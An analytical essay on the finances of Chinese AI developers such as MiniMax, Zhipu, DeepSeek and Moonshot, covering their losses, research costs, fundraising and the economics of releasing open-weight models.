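The 2025 figures come from MiniMax's annual report and Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026), which uses Zhipu's legal name.

An adjusted loss leaves out items that cost the company no cash, such as shares given to staff. MiniMax's full loss for 2025 was $1.87 billion, much larger than its adjusted loss, mostly because its early investors' preferred shares had risen in value and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Those shares became ordinary shares when MiniMax listed, so most of this loss won't recur.

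China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) therefore makes the two businesses look weaker than they were. Excluding paper losses, Zhipu lost about $9 for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax lost about $4.60. A year later, both lost between $2 and $2.50 per dollar.

Research and development accounts for most of MiniMax's remaining costs. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports research and development spending of $296.9 million, up 139% from a year earlier, and attributes the rise mainly to renting computers for training. Selling and administration together cost $57 million.

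Zhipu spent $317 million on research, up 34%, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company reports that API revenue per yuan spent on computing, for training and serving together, rose about 14-fold in a year. Total API revenue rose about 28-fold, so Zhipu's spending on computing must have roughly doubled.

Zhipu also reports that its cost of serving a token fell 80% between the start of the year and August while its average API price doubled, which is harder to reconcile with its accounts. Those changes would have raised its API margin from 18.9% in 2025 to above 90%, but the actual margin in the first half of this year was 24.6%. Some of the savings may have come after June, or customers may have moved to models that cost more to run. The accounts for the second half should show how much of the improvement is real.

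### How far sales have to grow

A developer can pay for its research from sales when gross profit equals research spending. If the margin and the research budget stay the same, revenue has to grow by this factor:

growth needed = (research spending / revenue) / gross margin

MiniMax spent $2.55 on research for each dollar of revenue, and its gross margin was 17.9%. At that margin, it would have needed about 14 times as much revenue for its gross profit to cover its research spending. At a 75% margin, which is in the range estimated for DeepSeek's API, it would have needed 3.4 times as much.

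| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending per $1 of revenue | $2.55 | $2.23 |
| Growth needed at the actual margin | 14-fold | 8.5-fold |
| Growth needed at a 75% margin | 3.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Growth needed at the actual margin, with selling and administration | 17-fold | 9.6-fold |
| September revenue compared with the first-half average | 3.4 times | 6.3 times |

By September MiniMax's sales had grown 3.4-fold, enough to cover about a quarter of its first-half research budget at its 17.9% margin, or all of it at DeepSeek's margin. Zhipu's sales had grown 6.3-fold, enough to cover about 70% of its first-half research spending even at its thin API margin.

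Research budgets won't stay the same, however. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, MiniMax's revenue grew 3.8-fold and its research spending 2.4-fold. If both kept growing at those rates and its gross margin stayed at 17.9%, gross profit would take about five and a half years to cover research spending. By then MiniMax would need more than $400 billion in annual revenue, about four times the combined rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in September. MiniMax will have to improve its margin or slow the growth of its research spending long before that.

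Zhipu's position is better, because its research spending rose by only a third while its revenue rose fivefold. But its research budget may soon grow much faster, given how much money it has raised.

### Share sales and high valuations

Investors cover most of the shortfall. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors and share sales, according to Rhodium figures reported by 虎嗅网. The 2026 total is nearly six times their combined annualised revenue.

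High valuations let the developers raise this money by selling small stakes. Investors valued Zhipu at about 46 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot at about 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Moonshot plans to raise about $3 billion by listing in Hong Kong at a value of around $50 billion, so it would sell about 6% of the company for three years' worth of revenue. It would have to sell about 14% at Anthropic's multiple, and most of the company at its late-2025 value of roughly $4 billion.

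MiniMax held $1.32 billion at the end of June, then raised about $2 billion in July from new shares and convertible bonds, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. That makes about $3.4 billion, enough to cover five to six years of losses at the first-half rate. If losses kept doubling every year, as they did between 2025 and 2026, the money would last two to three years.

MiniMax's bonds could shorten that. They fall due in 2027, and investors will want to exchange them for shares only if the shares are worth more than HK$335 each. Otherwise the company will have to repay about $830 million.

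Zhipu had less to spare in June. It held 4 billion yuan in cash, enough to cover about a year of losses, and had borrowed 2.2 billion yuan from banks. It then raised about 27 billion yuan in July and $5 billion in September, roughly $9 billion in total. At the first-half rate of loss, that would last more than 15 years, so Zhipu almost certainly plans to spend far more. Spending the $9 billion over three years would use $3 billion a year. To cover that from gross profit at its API margin, Zhipu would need about $12 billion in annual sales, nearly seven times its September revenue.

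Share sales can pay for several more generations of models, but only while investors remain optimistic. Rhodium Group concludes that continued expansion probably depends on the state of the stock market. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Zhipu's shares had risen more than 570% from their listing price and MiniMax's more than 470%, but that both sometimes moved by over 10% in a day.

### Parent companies, banks and the state

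A parent company can fund a developer for longer than most investors will. DeepSeek began with money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer. That money no longer seems to be enough, because DeepSeek has been seeking outside investors and preparing to list in Shanghai. In Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, a venture capital investor said DeepSeek wanted the money to pay for better models and to give staff shares so that they wouldn't leave for competitors that were going public.

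Alibaba has a much larger business to draw on, but it is also building data centres. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and their combined free cash flow turned negative. The free cash flow of five large American technology companies also fell, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they raised $163 billion of debt, mostly by selling long-term bonds.

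The Chinese companies have not yet turned to bonds, according to Rhodium. They may therefore have room to borrow, which would let Alibaba keep funding free models for years if it wanted to.

Chinese state funding is large, but most of it doesn't go to model developers. Over the past decade, government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. In 2026, state funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provided 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. Rhodium expects that more aggressive state investment would still focus on chips rather than on the companies that train models.

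China's state funding may outlast a stock market boom. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that Beijing used state capital in the same way to build its solar and electric vehicle industries. Model developers would benefit indirectly through cheaper and more plentiful chips, but they couldn't use the state funding to pay researchers.

State contracts bring in too little to cover much of developers' research spending. Zhipu's private deployment business, which includes its government work, made about 49 million yuan of gross profit in the first half of 2026, about 2% of the company's research spending.

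### Closed developers lose money too

Keeping model weights closed does not guarantee a profit. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That three-month loss is about as much as the six Chinese developers earn in a year.

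Closed developers can still do much better financially than the Chinese companies. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, although its research costs far more than theirs. In 2025 it spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It could afford this because its revenue and gross margin are much larger.

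Zhipu's accounts allow a rough test of how much of its shortfall comes from open weights. Other hosts handled about three quarters of the tokens for its GLM-5 model on OpenRouter. In the extreme case, Zhipu lost the same share of all its API business to other hosts and would have kept every customer with closed weights. Its API revenue in the first half would then have been four times as high, at 3.3 billion yuan. At the same margin, its gross profit, including private deployment, would have been about 860 million yuan, which would still have covered only 40% of its 2.13 billion yuan research spending.

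To cover all of it, Zhipu would also have had to charge nearly 40% more without losing any customers. Even the fourfold sales are unrealistic, because Zhipu was short of chips and OpenRouter's customers switch hosts more readily than other customers do.

Open weights therefore probably account for less than half of Zhipu's shortfall in early 2026. The rest comes from high research costs at a company whose sales had only just begun to grow. As sales grow, open weights will matter more, because the business lost to other hosts will be worth more relative to research costs. For MiniMax, the low margin is the bigger problem, and it comes partly from consumer apps, whose customers don't buy from other hosts.

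### Why a model has to be replaced so quickly

An AI developer can't cut research for a few years and let profits accumulate, as an ordinary company with a popular product could, because the price of any given level of ability falls so fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

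If that rate is steady, the price halves roughly every three months. Suppose a developer trains a model, never improves it, and has to match the market price for what the model can do. If customers keep using it just as much, its total revenue will equal less than five months of sales at the launch price, with about 88% arriving in the first ten months. The developer can delay the decline by selling more, but use would have to double roughly every three months to keep revenue level.

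MiniMax's customers used 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, but its annualised revenue grew only about fourfold between February and August. Although the periods don't match exactly and some of the extra tokens were probably repeats of earlier text billed at a discount, MiniMax was clearly earning far less per token.

Closed developers have to cut prices as well. On 30 July OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%. It then made Luna the default in the free version of ChatGPT, with unlimited text chat. The Standard's *China’s Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were also cutting prices while racing to launch new models.

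Developers avoid the price decline by releasing better models. Zhipu went from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3 in six versions over about 11 months. The models' score on an independent index of intelligence rose from 32 to 60, while the cost of a standard task stayed at about $0.20. Older abilities still get cheaper. For example, Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price.

Developers can delay the cost of a full training run by training an existing model further, which is cheaper. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by extending the last stage of GLM-5.2's training by one month, keeping the same design and size. The company reports that GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 in an internal coding test. But Zhipu expects these gains to run out, and is training a larger base model for its next generation.

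### Signs that free supply is ending

Developers can reduce what they give away without announcing any change of policy, and they have already begun to do so in four ways.

- Keeping the flagship closed is the clearest sign, since users lose the best model altogether. Alibaba now does this with some Qwen models, as Meta did with Muse Spark.
- Publishing the weights later matters more than it may seem. On the assumptions above, a developer that waited six months would collect about 72% of a model's lifetime sales before any other host could offer it. A 20-day delay would protect only 13%.
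- Tighter licences, such as those for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, mainly affect large companies. A lower revenue threshold, or a rule that covered internal use, would be a more serious change.
- Higher API prices can point either way. JP Morgan analyst Olivia Xu took Zhipu's price rise as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability, according to China Daily (2026). Higher prices help to pay for free models, but they also make it easier for other hosts to undercut the developer.

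Developers can delay releasing a model's weights for reasons other than money. Zhipu cited cybersecurity when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, and it reserves the model's most sensitive abilities for verified security researchers. It still argues that open releases are good business because wide use gives it the feedback it needs to improve its models. If delays spread to models with no special security risk, money would be the more likely reason.

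Some developers depend more on outside money than others. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so its costs can only be estimated roughly. At Rhodium's estimated company-wide margin of 45%, DeepSeek spends $55 on serving for every $100 of sales. If serving uses less than 30% of its computing and training uses the rest, training costs at least $128. Its gross profit of $45 would cover about a third of that. The estimate assumes that serving costs are all computing and that chips cost the same for serving and training.

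This table runs from the most dependent on new investment to the least:

| Developer | Share of research cost covered by gross profit | Other money | Limits on free models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 7% in the first half of 2026, about 24% at September's sales | About $2 billion raised in July | Larger commercial users need permission |
| Moonshot AI | Unknown | Planned listing of about $3 billion | Large hosts must sign an agreement |
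| DeepSeek | At most about a third of training computing | Planned Shanghai listing | None, but higher API prices |
| Zhipu | 12% in the first half of 2026, about 70% at September's sales | About $9 billion raised since July | Delayed weights for GLM-5.3 |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Shopping and cloud businesses | Some flagships closed, tighter licence for others |

MiniMax would suffer most if investors lost interest, because its sales cover the smallest known share of its research costs. Moonshot's place in this ranking is a guess, since it has published no accounts and its listing could still fail or raise less than planned. DeepSeek and Zhipu could swap places, because Zhipu's share holds only if its research spending stays as low as it was before it raised $9 billion.

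Alibaba is the least likely to run out of money, but it has already gone further than the others in keeping its best models closed. A developer that needs investors has a reason to keep releasing open models that attract attention, at least until it has sold its shares.
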